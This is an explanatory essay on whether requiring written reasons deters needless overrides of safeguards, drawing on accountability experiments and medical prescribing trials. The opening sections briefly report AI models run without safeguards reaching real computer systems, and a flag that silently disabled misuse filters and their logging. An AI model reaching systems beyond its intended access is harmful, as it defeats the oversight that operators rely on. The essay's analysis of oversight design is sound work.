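# Written justification requirements for loosening AI safeguards

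## What a written justification requirement is and how it could work

A written justification requirement is a rule that lets people switch off or weaken a protection only if they record their reasons in writing. For example, an engineer at an AI company may want to run a test with a model's misuse filter off. The filter is a classifier, a separate model that screens the main model's inputs and outputs and can block them. The company's software will turn the filter off on request, but only after the engineer types something in a box labelled "reason". The engineer may write just "testing", or two careful sentences on why the test needs unfiltered output and when the filter will come back on.

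Wanting to loosen a safeguard is ordinary. A filter that blocks help with hacking also hides how good the model is at hacking. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that outside testers of the company's models' cyber skills work with reduced safeguards for this reason. The same post describes three incidents in which models running without those safeguards got into real computer systems because a misconfigured test environment had left the internet open. So a company can't simply forbid such requests or approve them all. Requiring a written justification is a low-effort way to try to sort them.

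### Terms, and three neighbours of the requirement

The filter's normal state is a safety default, a protective setting or rule that applies unless someone changes it. Turning the filter off for one test is an override, a single decision to depart from the default. Loosening is any change that weakens a safeguard, whether one override or a rewritten policy. Boilerplate is stock text that would fit almost any case and so gives no information about the case at hand. The one-word justification "Testing" is boilerplate, and so is a polished paragraph pasted from last month's request.

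Written justifications are often combined with approvals, logs and warnings, and people easily confuse them. An approval is a second person's consent, which that person can give without seeing any reasons. A log is an automatic record of who did what and when. A warning describes a danger to the engineer and requires a click. An organization can have all three without anybody writing a reason. Microsoft's guide *Configure Azure resource role settings in Privileged Identity Management* lists a business justification, a ticket number and another person's approval as separate options in a service that gives administrators extra powers for a limited time.

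Suppose a company switches on all of those options in the same week and overrides then fall by half. The approver may account for the entire drop, even if the written reasons had no effect. Much of the evidence on written reasons has this problem, because other measures were introduced at the same time. Overrides can also go unrecorded. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that one internal flag had disabled both the filters and their logging for eleven months.

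### Four ways it could work

**Effort.** Writing takes time, so people who care little about an override will not bother. Matthew Stephenson's *A Costly Signaling Theory of Hard Look Review* (2006) applies this idea to US courts, which review regulations that expert agencies issue. Judges often cannot follow the science, so they demand a thorough explanation instead. Lawyers call this hard look review. Stephenson accepts the critics' point that judges may be unable to assess the explanation's content. But he argues that judges can still infer that the agency values the rule, because it would not use scarce staff time to defend a rule it thought barely worthwhile.

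Stephenson's example is a workplace rule that might save anywhere from 0 to 20 lives a year, with every number equally likely. The agency thinks the rule is worth having if it saves more than 6 lives, and the court only if it saves more than 12. Before the agency acts, the court's best guess is 10, so it would reject the rule. Once the agency acts, the court can rule out anything below 6, so its best guess rises to 13 and it upholds the rule. If the agency must also write an explanation, and the work involved raises its threshold from 6 lives to 8 (a figure added here to extend the example), the court can rule out anything below 8, and its best guess rises to 14.

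Friction, the time and effort that a requirement adds to an action, can change behaviour even when nobody has to give a reason. *Show Your Hand* examines a US procurement law that imposes extra data demands on contracts above a price threshold. Above that threshold, contracting officers sought more bids and wrote fewer sole-source contracts (those on which only one supplier may bid), apparently to avoid the data demands. If a written justification works because of the effort it takes, boilerplate is harmless as long as each text still takes time to produce, but the effect disappears once people can paste it.

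Writing a justification may also make the person think the request through. Appellate judges say that some tentative rulings "won't write", meaning that the argument proves unsound when they try to write it down. An engineer who tries to explain why the filter must be off may notice that a filtered run would do. Psychologists have tested this effect in the laboratory. Sceptics reply that people decide first and find reasons afterwards. Stephenson quotes one sceptic, Martin Shapiro, who describes agencies as dressing up their guesses in "costumes of technocratic rationality".

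Even a thoughtful person may not respond to the box by finding out more. In *Bureaucratic Decision Costs and Endogenous Agency Expertise*, Stephenson showed that making an action more laborious can lead a decision-maker to investigate more or to investigate less. Applied to the filter, this means that an engineer who would otherwise switch it off without checking has more reason to check, because learning that the override is pointless would save them the writing. An engineer who would otherwise leave it on has less reason to investigate, because acting on any case they found for an override would require writing a justification.

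Boilerplate justifications are weaker evidence of a lack of reflection than they seem, because the file contains only texts from people who went ahead with the override. Someone who started writing, reconsidered and closed the window has no justification on file. If the requirement makes people reflect, overrides should fall by more than the added effort alone would explain, even where the submitted justifications are boilerplate.

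Someone who expects a reviewer to read their justification knows that a weak reason could lead to a refusal or an awkward conversation. This is accountability, the expectation of having to explain a decision to someone who can respond to it. The justification doesn't have to be public to have this effect. *Secret Reason-Giving*, a paper on national security decisions, argues that reasons kept inside government still constrain the people who give them. This matters for company safeguards because outsiders will seldom see the justifications.

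Boilerplate that persists for years is strong evidence against this mechanism. If reviewers read the justifications and objected to stock phrases, they would send them back, and people would stop submitting them. When the stock phrases continue, either nobody is reading the justifications or the reviewers don't mind.

Written reasons also let someone check later which overrides still have a purpose and remove the rest. CERT NZ's *Enforcing the principle of least privilege*, official New Zealand advice on computer security, tells organizations to record the justification for each grant of administrative access because the list could serve a later review. If the requirement works this way, the number of overrides need not fall when it is introduced, but should fall when somebody audits the list.

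When staff enter boilerplate such as "testing", an auditor can still count overrides and see who made them, but cannot tell which ones to end. To avoid this problem, staff can attach a structured justification, such as a customer case number, to sensitive actions, as Google describes in its public guidance on secure systems. Software can then check that the data a support worker viewed belongs to the customer who opened that case, which would be much harder with free text. A case number helps only if something checks it. According to Microsoft's instructions, its ticket field is for information only and the service does not compare the entry with any ticketing system, so an invented number would pass.

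### A simple model

A small model shows how these pieces interact. It is an illustration with invented numbers, all in minutes of the engineer's time. A person overrides if

b > c + qL

where b is the private benefit of the override, c is the cost of writing the reason, q is the chance that someone examines the reason, and L is the loss to the writer if that examiner finds it poor. Effort enters through c and the reader through qL. Reflection would work by lowering the person's own estimate of b. An audit raises q, since an auditor is a reader who comes late.

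Suppose a careless request would save the engineer 30 minutes, but any examiner would find its reason poor. A warranted request would save 120 minutes, and its L is near zero because the reason is good.

| Request | b | c | qL | c + qL | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless, full text, reader (q = 0.1, L = 300) | 30 | 20 | 30 | 50 | Deterred |
| Careless, full text, no reader | 30 | 20 | 0 | 20 | Goes ahead |
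| Careless, template, reader | 30 | 1 | 30 | 31 | Barely deterred |
| Careless, template, no reader | 30 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Goes ahead |
| Warranted, full text | 120 | 20 | about 0 | about 20 | Goes ahead |
| Warranted, template | 120 | 1 | about 0 | about 1 | Goes ahead |

Without a reviewer, neither a justification written in full nor a pasted template stops the careless request here, and the template takes only a minute. Writing a full justification takes 20 minutes, which uses up most of the requester's gain, so the reviewer can deter careless requests by examining about one request in 30. With a one-minute template, the reviewer must examine almost one in ten. An organization whose staff have learned to paste therefore needs roughly three times as much reading for the same protection.

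The reviewer has to actually read the justification, so having a reviewer in the process does not settle the value of q. Anthropic found, for example, that its staff had sometimes dismissed as false alarms training environments that automated monitors had rightly flagged. L also stays near zero for warranted requests only if the reviewer can recognize a good reason, because a reviewer who judges by polish will penalize sound requests that are poorly written.

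Two failures follow from the same inequality. The first is the careless request made under deadline pressure. Suppose an engineer facing a product launch would save 240 minutes by switching the filter off now. The requirement offsets only 50 of those minutes, so the override goes ahead. To deter it with the same L, someone would have to examine nearly three-quarters of such requests. Stephenson's theory fails here because it explicitly assumes that the requester's benefit rises and falls, on average, with the value the reviewer would see. A deadline raises the benefit without changing that value. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review of the company's own report of that name, makes a similar point about changes to safety thresholds, advising readers to "expect rationalizations to occur as you rush to make releases".

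The other failure is that the requirement deters good overrides that bring little benefit to the person who must ask for them. An engineer will not spend 20 minutes on a form to save 15, even if the request is warranted and nobody will read the form. The test may matter a great deal to the company, but only the engineer spends time writing. A shorter form would keep this request but protect less against careless ones. A longer form may not give more information. *Arbitrariness Review Made Reasonable* (2025) makes a strong version of this complaint about US regulation, arguing that the courts' demands lead agencies to spend time and money on "impenetrable explanations". Such text may be as useless to a reviewer as a single word, and it takes longer to read.

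### Three questions for every case

An evaluation of the requirement should check whether it reduced the number of overrides, whether the overrides it prevented were the right ones to prevent, and whether the written justifications had any substance. A case from US government purchasing shows why all three checks are necessary.

Federal law treats competition as the default for contracts. From March 2011, officials awarding contracts under a programme for disadvantaged small businesses had to justify in writing any decision to award more than $20 million without competition. Smaller contracts were exempt, and the legal test for allowing a no-bid award did not change. *Empty Reasons?* (Stiglitz 2025) used the smaller contracts as a comparison group and found that the requirement substantially increased competition for the large ones. A 2021 draft put the increase at about 35 percentage points,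 or about 50 when it instead compared contracts just above and just below the threshold. The 50-point estimate deserves less weight because the published version reports that sophisticated firms had sorted themselves around the threshold.

So overrides fell substantially. SmallGovCon's *Large DoD 8(a) Sole Source Contracts Have Dropped By 86.5%* reports that congressional auditors also found a drop in the Defense Department's large no-bid awards in the programme, though this is a cruder before-and-after comparison that doesn't rule out other causes.

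It is much less clear whether the right awards fell. The draft also shows that the number of large awards of every kind fell by roughly half relative to small ones. Stiglitz says the data cannot separate indefensible favours from good contracts that officials gave up on. Some good contracts may also have been delayed, a risk that *Assessing the Impact of Requiring Justification and Approval Review for Sole Source* (Moore, Cox and colleagues, 2012) raised soon after the rule began. The share of awards going to firms with tribal owners fell by about 35 percentage points, while the share going to firms based around Washington rose by about 21. The tribal firms may have held more of the indefensible contracts, or the Washington firms may have had better lawyers, in which case the requirement partly selected for skill with paperwork.

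Stiglitz measured awards and did not grade the justifications. The rule also required approval by a more senior official and publication online, so the fall in no-bid awards could have come from the effort of writing, second thoughts, the need for approval, or fear of embarrassment. Because the justifications were public, reading a few hundred of them could have narrowed down the possible explanations.

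## Experiments on people who must give reasons

Stiglitz's purchasing data could not show whether officials thought harder about no-bid contracts or just avoided an unpleasant procedure. Experiments can get closer to an answer because experimenters randomly assign who has to explain a decision, to whom, and when they learn that they must. Most experiments vary accountability rather than the writing itself, and most use students, but they still give the best available account of how a written justification requirement could affect someone's thinking.

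### When expecting to explain yourself helps

*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999), the standard survey of this research, covers when accountability reduces bias, makes no difference or makes bias worse. People think more carefully and self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to someone whose views they don't know and who is well informed, has a legitimate reason for asking and cares how they reached the decision. These conditions are demanding, and Philip Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability "do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice".

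Tetlock's explanation assumes that people avoid mental effort when they can. People who know what the reader thinks can simply agree, and people who have already taken a position can look for arguments in its favour. Those who can do neither have to anticipate objections from several directions, which takes more thought.

*Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) tested this explanation on 325 people. Participants marked their opinions on four political questions, including the death penalty and university tuition, and had five minutes to list their private thoughts. Some expected no discussion afterwards, while others expected to justify their opinions in a taped discussion with another participant who was liberal, conservative or of unknown views. Some listed their thoughts before marking their opinions and others afterwards, but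 everyone knew from the start whether to expect a discussion.

Scorers then rated the complexity of the listed thoughts from 1 to 7. A score of 1 meant that the writer saw only one point of view, and a 3 meant that the writer saw two sides without connecting them.

| Expected listener | Thoughts listed before taking a position | Thoughts listed after taking a position |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 |
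| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Expecting an unknown listener raised the complexity of people's thoughts by about half a point when they wrote them down before committing themselves, but lowered it by a quarter of a point when they wrote afterwards. Thoughts written afterwards for an unknown listener were also more one-sided, with 88% coming from the dominant political side, compared with about 75% of those written beforehand.

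When participants didn't expect a listener, the order made almost no difference. This is some evidence against the idea that writing makes people reflect even if nobody reads the result, but it doesn't refute it, because the experiment had no group that decided without writing.

The experiment also measured conformity, on a seven-point scale where higher numbers are more liberal. Among people who wrote their thoughts before marking their opinions, those with no listener averaged 4.80, those expecting a liberal listener 5.49, and those expecting a conservative one 4.37. The shift towards the listener largely disappeared among people who marked their opinions first, which surprised the researchers. They concluded that people shifted because they worked through the listener's point of view, not because they agreed automatically. Writing before deciding therefore encouraged self-criticism when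 people didn't know the listener's views, and agreement when they did.

These effects are modest. Even the highest-scoring group averaged well below 3, so most of its members still wrote from more or less one point of view. Complexity is also different from accuracy, since a paragraph can be balanced and still defend a bad decision.

### Professionals who write their reasons down

*Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes*, a later Dutch study, used a task that resembles an engineer's decision on an override more closely than discussing the death penalty does. It adapted a 1983 experiment by Tetlock in which students acted as jurors in a murder case. Participants in the Dutch study read 18 pieces of evidence, nine pointing each way, on whether the chief executive of a bankrupt semi-public organization had mismanaged it. Everyone rated the likelihood of mismanagement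 from 0 to 100 and then justified the rating in writing.

The researchers first ran this with 86 students and 77 professional regulators. Some participants' instructions mentioned that others would assess their judgments. This made no difference, and discussions afterwards revealed that some people had missed or ignored that part. With a third group, 85 judges and other legal professionals, the researchers made the assessment harder to overlook. Some participants expected to explain their judgment face to face to colleagues and professors in the same workshop. They recalled more of the evidence correctly and made fewer mistakes than the rest, but were no better at weighing the two sides.

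All of these people wrote a justification, whether or not they expected to discuss it. The students and regulators still made an elementary error. Those who read the incriminating evidence last gave harsher ratings than those who read it first, and the difference was, if anything, larger among the regulators. A box labelled "reason" with small print about possible review resembles the weak version of this experiment, which had no effect. The weak and strong versions can't be compared cleanly, because the researchers changed the participants as well as the wording. But within the third group they assigned accountability at random, and expecting a conversation improved recall and accuracy even though the writing requirement was the same for everyone.

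The wider literature is more encouraging about accountability. *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* (Aleksovska, Schillemans and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2019) reviewed 266 experiments from articles published between 1970 and 2016. It found many desirable effects on how individuals decide and behave, but cautioned that the findings do not always transfer to public administration. According to the Dutch study, about 83% of the research in that review took place in laboratories, 73% used student samples, and the effects were consistently larger for students than for professionals. The Dutch study also reports that the most common effect was that accountable people took longer to decide. A company should therefore expect a smaller improvement than the typical experiment found, and should not treat extra minutes spent on a form as proof of a better decision.

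### Answering for the method or for the result

Researchers distinguish process accountability, which means explaining how you reached a decision, from outcome accountability, which means answering for how it turned out. An engineer whose manager asks only whether the product launched on time is under outcome accountability. Experimenters usually create process accountability by telling people in advance that they will have to explain their reasoning, in writing or in an interview, which is close to what a written justification requirement does.

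Aljaž Sluga's dissertation *Hour of Judgment* reviews experiments that compare process accountability, where people must explain their method, with outcome accountability, where they must answer for the result. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates found in 1996 that people judged probabilities more accurately under process accountability. In a 1992 experiment by Simonson and Staw, people under process accountability put fewer additional resources into a failing course of action than those under outcome accountability. Most later comparisons also favour process accountability. An important exception is when the person reading the explanation expects a particular method that is wrong for the task. People then do better when they answer only for results.

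If these findings are right, asking why an engineer wants the filter off should work better than penalizing the engineer when something goes wrong. But the support for them is thinner than the number of studies suggests. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in an online catalogue of replications, lists one attempt to repeat Simonson and Staw's experiment, by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues in 2021, and classes it as a failure. They first copied the original as closely as they could, then tried a stronger form of accountability, and did not reproduce the effect either time. Sluga notes that research comparing process and outcome accountability has almost no independent replications. The general preference for process accountability is plausible, but relying on the size of any one result would be a mistake.

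The claim that people defend their past choices has somewhat better support, although it has also had to be narrowed. In a 1979 business simulation, Fox and Staw found that decision-makers committed the most resources to a failing policy when they had little job security and answered to a sceptical board. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support for an earlier Staw study on whether people commit more to a failing decision when they are personally responsible for it.

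### Whether readers notice an empty reason

The experiments so far concern people who give reasons, but a famous study of photocopier queues, often cited as evidence that any reason will do, concerns people who receive them. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) approached 120 adults who were about to use a copier at the City University of New York. The experimenter asked to go first, with either 5 or 20 pages to copy. Some people heard no reason, some heard a real one ("because I'm in a rush"), and others heard an empty one that applies to anyone who wants to use a copier ("because I have to make copies"). The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages than the person waiting, and as large if the experimenter had more.

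| Favour | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% agreed (9 of 15) | 93% (14 of 15) | 94% (15 of 16) |
| Large | 24% agreed (6 of 25) | 24% (6 of 25) | 42% (10 of 24) |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one when the favour was small, but no better than giving no reason when the favour was large. Langer and colleagues concluded that people respond to the form of a request when little is at stake, and pay attention to its content when agreeing would take some effort.

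They found something similar with written requests. They collected 83 memos from secretaries' wastepaper baskets and found that most were unsigned requests. They then sent 40 secretaries a memo that asked only for its own return, to a room that did not exist. Nine of the ten who received it as an unsigned request sent it back, compared with 60% of those who received it in a less familiar format. This experiment is arguably closer to an approver's inbox than the copier one, though the groups were tiny.

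The numbers in the copier study are also small. The empty reason's whole advantage over no reason comes from five people, since 14 agreed instead of 9. A post on a Columbia University statistics blog, *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), calculates the uncertainty. With small and large favours combined, the empty reason raised agreement from 37.5% to 50%, a difference of 12.5 percentage points with a standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation) of about 11. The evidence that the empty reason helps more with small favours than with large ones is also weak, with a difference of 33 points and a standard error of 19. The post also shows that popular accounts regularly leave out the requests for large favours and describe "because" as a word that works on everyone.

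Later studies have cast doubt on the finding. *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (Folkes, 1985) reports two copier studies, with 42 and 96 people, neither of which reproduced the original result. In another of its studies, with 82 people, the content of the reason mattered, and "because I feel really sick" won more agreement than "because I don't want to wait". Folkes did not use exactly the original conditions, and Langer and colleagues replied that their claim had always been limited: "People are sometimes mindful and sometimes not." More recently, researchers added reasons such as "because your participation is precious" to text messages reminding teenagers to wear an activity monitor. According to the consultancy Irrational Labs, teenagers who received these reasons wore it no more than those who received plain reminders.

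The copier study is therefore poor evidence that reviewers accept boilerplate, but it does raise a worry. In that experiment, a large favour was one that took more of the person's time. A reviewer usually loses no time by approving an override, and refusing may start an argument, so approval is a small favour however dangerous the override is. Empty reasons will get through in exactly these cases if Langer and colleagues are right, but reviewers will notice them if Folkes is right. A company could find out by adding a few deliberately empty requests to the queue and counting the approvals.

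### When giving reasons makes a choice worse

Some research suggests that stating reasons can worsen an otherwise sound choice. In the best-known example, published by Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler in 1991, students rated several strawberry jams. Those who first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam gave ratings that agreed less with expert tasters' opinions. The usual explanation is that people list the reasons that are easiest to put into words, then adjust their preference to match.

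In a related result that Sluga describes, Eskenazi found that people who expected to explain their method did worse on word puzzles that require sudden insight than people who expected to explain nothing. More deliberate, step-by-step thinking may make such problems harder to solve.

A request to switch off a misuse filter is quite different from a judgment of taste or a word puzzle, because the case for an override should consist of things an engineer can state, such as what the test measures, which systems the model can reach and when the filter will come back on. If the engineer can't state them, that is a good reason to keep the filter on.

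The jam result might carry over in one way. An experienced engineer can usually write down the benefit of an override ("we need unfiltered output") much more easily than a feeling that something about the test environment looks wrong. A form that asks only for reasons in favour could lead the engineer to give that feeling too little weight. No experiment here tests this, but if it happens, the requirement would push people towards overriding. If the form also asked what could go wrong, the engineer would at least have a place to record the worry.

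### What this predicts for an override form

If an engineer fills in the form only after deciding to switch the filter off, the 1989 experiment predicts that the justification will be one-sided, and more so if the engineer expects someone to question it. A reviewer would then receive confident arguments for overriding and learn little about the doubts behind them. Writing the justification at this stage is also unlikely to change the engineer's mind.

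The form could still prevent some overrides, because fear of a critical reader (qL in the simple model) deters people without improving their thinking. So if overrides fell after a company introduced a late form, that would not show that its engineers were thinking more carefully.

Software can require an engineer to give a reason before it turns off the filter, much as doctors in the antibiotic trial had to give one while prescribing. But the engineer has often already decided to turn it off by then. To get the benefit seen in the experiment, the company would probably have to ask for the reason while the engineer is planning the test and could still choose a filtered version.

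A manager known to want speed creates a different problem, because staff may shift their views to match the manager's. Participants in the 1989 experiment moved towards the views of a listener whose views they knew, and there is some evidence that working professionals respond to their audience too. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated advertising meeting with real agency staff, in which accountability could encourage them to emphasize what was acceptable to the people they answered to instead of the most accurate information. Hall (2015) lists flawed performance evaluations among the recorded harms of accountability. For example, managers who must justify ratings to the employees they are rating tend to rate them too highly.

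An engineer writing for the impatient manager will therefore cite the launch date, and the manager will accept it. In the model, L is then close to zero for a careless request, so the request goes ahead even if the manager reads every word. If keeping the filter on would delay the launch, the engineer may find caution harder to justify than the override, and the requirement could lead to more overrides.

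If the form went to a security specialist instead, engineers would still tailor their reasons to the reader, but now towards caution, and some would give up on useful tests. For performance ratings, Sluga suggests adding a second audience with conflicting preferences. A company could do the same with overrides, or it could wait until the engineer has submitted the form and then pick a reader at random from a pool that includes both product and security staff. The engineer could then expect an informed reader without knowing which arguments that reader would favour.

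## Doctors who must justify antibiotics

The best causal evidence on written justification requirements comes from American doctors treating coughs and colds. Most of these infections are viral, so antibiotics don't help, but doctors often prescribe them anyway, partly because patients seem to want a prescription. *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment of acute respiratory infections* (Persell, Friedberg and colleagues, 2013) reports that these infections account for about a tenth of US outpatient visits and 44% of outpatient antibiotic prescriptions. Earlier campaigns of education, feedback and incentives had usually cut prescribing by only about 10%. The researchers suspected that most doctors already knew the guidelines, so they designed a trial of methods that didn't depend on teaching.

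Daniella Meeker and colleagues published the trial's results in 2016. It ran for 18 months in 47 primary care practices in Boston and Los Angeles, with 248 volunteer clinicians. Here the safety default is to give no antibiotic for a cold, acute bronchitis or flu, and each prescription is an override. The researchers tested three interventions: a written justification, a pop-up list of alternative treatments, and regular emails comparing each clinician with the colleagues who prescribed least. They randomly assigned each practice to none, one, two or all three. Clinicians in every practice, including the controls, took a short course on the guidelines.

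### What the doctor saw

A doctor in a justification practice who ordered an antibiotic for acute bronchitis saw an alert with a brief summary of the guideline. To go ahead, the doctor ticked a box and typed a reason into a free-text field. The alert included a warning that the text would go into the patient's medical record, where other clinicians could read it. If the doctor typed nothing, the record would show "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given", but nothing appeared if the doctor cancelled the order.

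A doctor could still prescribe antibiotics without writing a justification, but a slightly embarrassing sentence would then appear in the patient's file. Nobody had to approve the prescription, and the only reader would be a colleague who happened to open the file. The trial is therefore a better test of written justification alone than the purchasing rule that Stiglitz studied, which also required approval and publication.

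Persell and colleagues expected the prompt to signal that prescribing broke professional standards, to make doctors think about their colleagues' opinion, and to make withholding an antibiotic take less effort than prescribing one. The trial can't separate these effects.

### How far prescribing fell

The table gives the share of visits for colds, bronchitis and flu at which clinicians prescribed an antibiotic. Some practices had more than one intervention, and the figures in the last column are adjusted for that and for trends before the trial.

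| Practices | At the start | After 18 months | Fall, in points | Fall beyond controls, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 24.1% | 13.1% | 11.0 | |
| Written justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 18.1 | 7.0 (2.9 to 9.1) |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 16.0 | 5.0 (−0.1 to 7.8) |
| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | 16.3 | 5.2 (1.6 to 6.9) |

The best estimate is that the justification requirement itself prevented 7 antibiotic prescriptions per 100 visits, though the true figure could plausibly be as low as 3 or as high as 9. Prescribing also fell by 11 points in the control practices, which had no prompt. Doctors in both groups were already moving away from antibiotics for these infections, had just taken the course, and knew that researchers were counting prescriptions. An organization that looked only at its own figures would therefore overstate the effect, reporting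 that the requirement cut prescribing by more than three-quarters.

Seven percentage points is still a large effect. If the justification practices had followed the same trend as the controls, they would have ended at about 12% instead of 5%, so the requirement seems to have prevented more than half of the prescriptions that would otherwise have remained. Those prescriptions were probably the right ones to prevent, because the researchers counted only diagnoses for which guidelines advise against antibiotics and excluded patients with other illnesses that might have changed the advice.

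It is less clear that the writing caused the effect. The suggested-alternatives alert also interrupted the doctor, without asking for a reason, and its estimated effect was only 2 points smaller. That arm's effect was far from statistically significant, but a 2-point gap between two such uncertain estimates doesn't show that writing a reason works better than being interrupted. The peer-comparison emails did about as well without a prompt. Their subject line was either "You are a top performer" or "You are not a top performer. You are prescribing too many unnecessary antibiotics."

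The prompt appeared after the doctor had diagnosed the patient and chosen a drug. The laboratory experiments suggest that writing at that stage mostly produces one-sided defences, yet prescribing still fell. The reminder, the extra effort and the thought of a colleague reading the note are likelier causes of the drop than better reasoning.

### A pilot in which everyone improved

A smaller trial shows how badly a before-and-after comparison can mislead. *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* (Persell, Doctor and colleagues, 2016) reports a year-long test of the same three interventions on 28 clinicians at one Chicago clinic. Prescribing fell from 22.2% of visits to 4.7% among clinicians who had to justify antibiotics, and from 29.4% to 5.9% among those who didn't. After adjustment for each clinician's earlier prescribing, the odds of a prescription were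 almost identical with and without the justification prompt (an odds ratio of 0.98, where 1 means no difference).

This is weak evidence against the requirement. The 28 clinicians together wrote only 46 of these prescriptions during the trial year, so the interval around the odds ratio runs from 0.42 to 2.29. The data would fit a prompt that halved prescribing or one that doubled it. Persell and colleagues suspect that clinicians improved because they knew about the study, or because they worked alongside colleagues in other groups. Prescribing had also fallen to about 5%, which left little for any prompt to prevent. The larger trial reduced the risk of colleagues influencing each other by randomizing whole practices, each in its own building.

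The pilot's main result covered only diagnoses that don't call for antibiotics, so a doctor could have hidden unchanged prescribing by recording a cold as sinusitis, for which antibiotics are sometimes appropriate. The researchers compared the mix of diagnoses before and during the pilot and found no sign that anyone did this. Engineers might likewise relabel requests so that fewer count as overrides, and a company should check for shifts in how requests are labelled.

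### After the prompts were switched off

Jeffrey Linder and colleagues followed the practices from the main trial for a year after the interventions ended, covering 7,489 visits. *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship*, an article from the infectious-disease news service CIDRAP, gives the prescribing rates, though the starting figures differ slightly from the trial's closing ones.

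| Practices | When the interventions ended | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 14.2% | 11.8% |
| Written justification | 6.1% | 10.2% |
| Suggested alternatives | 7.4% | 8.8% |
| Peer comparison | 4.8% | 6.3% |

The gap between justification practices and controls shrank from 8.1 points to 1.6 and was no longer statistically significant. About a third of the narrowing came from the controls, which kept improving, and the rest came from doctors in the justification practices, who started prescribing more antibiotics again.

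The relapse fits effort and accountability better than a change in how these doctors thought about bronchitis. Effort and accountability ended when the justification box was removed, whereas a change in thinking should have preserved more of the benefit. Only the peer-comparison practices still prescribed significantly less than controls. Linder and colleagues suggested that doctors may quickly notice when a prompt stops appearing, and that the peer-comparison emails may have made careful prescribing part of doctors' self-image. The study covered volunteers and lasted only a year, but it gives an organization little reason to hope that habits formed under a temporary requirement will last after it ends.

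### What doctors typed

The antibiotic results are about prescriptions, and the best description of what doctors type into a justification box comes from a different study. *A Qualitative Description of Clinician Free-Text Rationales Entered within Accountable Justification Interventions* (2022) analysed every reason that 50 primary care clinicians in Chicago entered during three pilot projects in 2019. The prompts appeared when clinicians ordered opioids, risky medicines for older patients, or tests that older patients rarely need. They closely followed the antibiotic prompt, including the sentence that appeared if a clinician typed nothing.

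The 560 reasons averaged 29 characters, slightly longer than the entry "acute pain, short course". Many consisted of a diagnosis, such as "anxiety". Others added context, such as the stock phrase that benefits outweigh risks or the more useful "has tried 4 other therapies". Some recorded a conversation with the patient, occasionally in detail and occasionally just as "discussed". One clinician wrote "covering for Dr. X", which doesn't explain why the patient needed the order.

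Three doctors on the research team then scored each written reason from 1 (likely appropriate) to 9 (likely inappropriate). They put 65% of the reasons in the uncertain middle and had to discuss 70% before agreeing on a category. They concluded that most of the reasons, on their own, did not clearly represent sound decisions.

This doesn't show that the decisions were bad, because the raters saw only the text, without the rest of the patient's record. "Shingles" may be a good reason for a strong painkiller, but one word doesn't show whether the doctor had tried anything else. The result is more worrying for anyone who plans to use such texts to review overrides, because three qualified doctors with time to discuss each case could not tell most of the good overrides from the bad ones.

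The typed reasons were more useful for fixing the alerts. For example, some clinicians justified a urine test by typing in a urinary symptom. If they had recorded that symptom as a diagnosis, the alert would never have appeared. The study recommends reading the reasons soon after a prompt goes live, so that the organization can stop it from interrupting people who are doing the right thing. An AI company could do the same if its engineers kept giving the same good reason for turning a filter off.

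### Opioids and unnecessary tests

Two larger trials have since tested justification prompts outside antibiotics, with different results.

*Effect of Different Interventions to Help Primary Care Clinicians Avoid Unsafe Opioid Prescribing* (Kraemer, Althouse et al., 2022) reports a trial covering 22,616 patients with new back pain, joint pain, headaches and similar complaints at 48 practices in Pennsylvania and Utah. None had received an opioid in the past year. In every practice, ordering an opioid for these patients triggered an alert with safety advice and alternatives. Some practices also required a typed reason, some sent clinicians monthly emails comparing them with colleagues, and some did both. Because the control practices also had an alert, this trial comes closer than the antibiotic one to testing the effect of the written reason alone.

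Clinicians prescribed an opioid to 4.2% of patients in the alert-only practices, 3.6% where they also had to give a reason, 2.6% where they got the emails and 1.9% where they had both. After adjustment for differences between practices and health systems, requiring a reason lowered the odds of a prescription by 26%, but the confidence interval ran from a 54% reduction to an 18% increase. The emails lowered the odds by 40%, a statistically significant reduction.

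The null result has several possible explanations other than the requirement being ineffective. The health systems' software committees had asked the researchers not to flag empty fields, so doctors could leave the justification blank without an embarrassing note appearing. Opioid prescribing had also fallen sharply before the trial began. The researchers had planned for a prescribing rate of about 20% but found 3%, which left too few prescriptions to detect a moderate effect. The trial also recorded an alert before only 394 of the 703 prescriptions, so either many doctors never saw the prompt or the logs were incomplete.

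The emails' apparent success also needs a caveat, because practices in the email groups already seemed to prescribe less in the months before the first email went out. Kraemer and colleagues suggest that clinicians knew the emails were coming and adjusted early. But the team could not obtain accurate data from before the trial, so these practices may have prescribed less all along.

*Reducing Care Overuse in Older Patients Using Professional Norms and Accountability* (Persell, Petito and colleagues, 2024) reports a more encouraging result for unnecessary tests, from an 18-month trial that randomized 60 practices with 371 clinicians in and around Chicago. One target was the PSA blood test for prostate cancer in men aged 76 or over, for whom the harms of screening can easily outweigh the benefits. A doctor who ordered the test saw a warning about harms and a statement that most colleagues rarely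 or never used it at that age. To go ahead, the doctor had to either enter a reason, which appeared in the record under the heading "Testing Justification", or leave the words "No justification given" there.

PSA testing fell from 32.0 to 28.5 per 100 men a year in these practices but rose from 28.2 to 32.4 in practices that received only an online lesson. The adjusted difference was 8.7 per 100 (interval 7.1 to 10.2).

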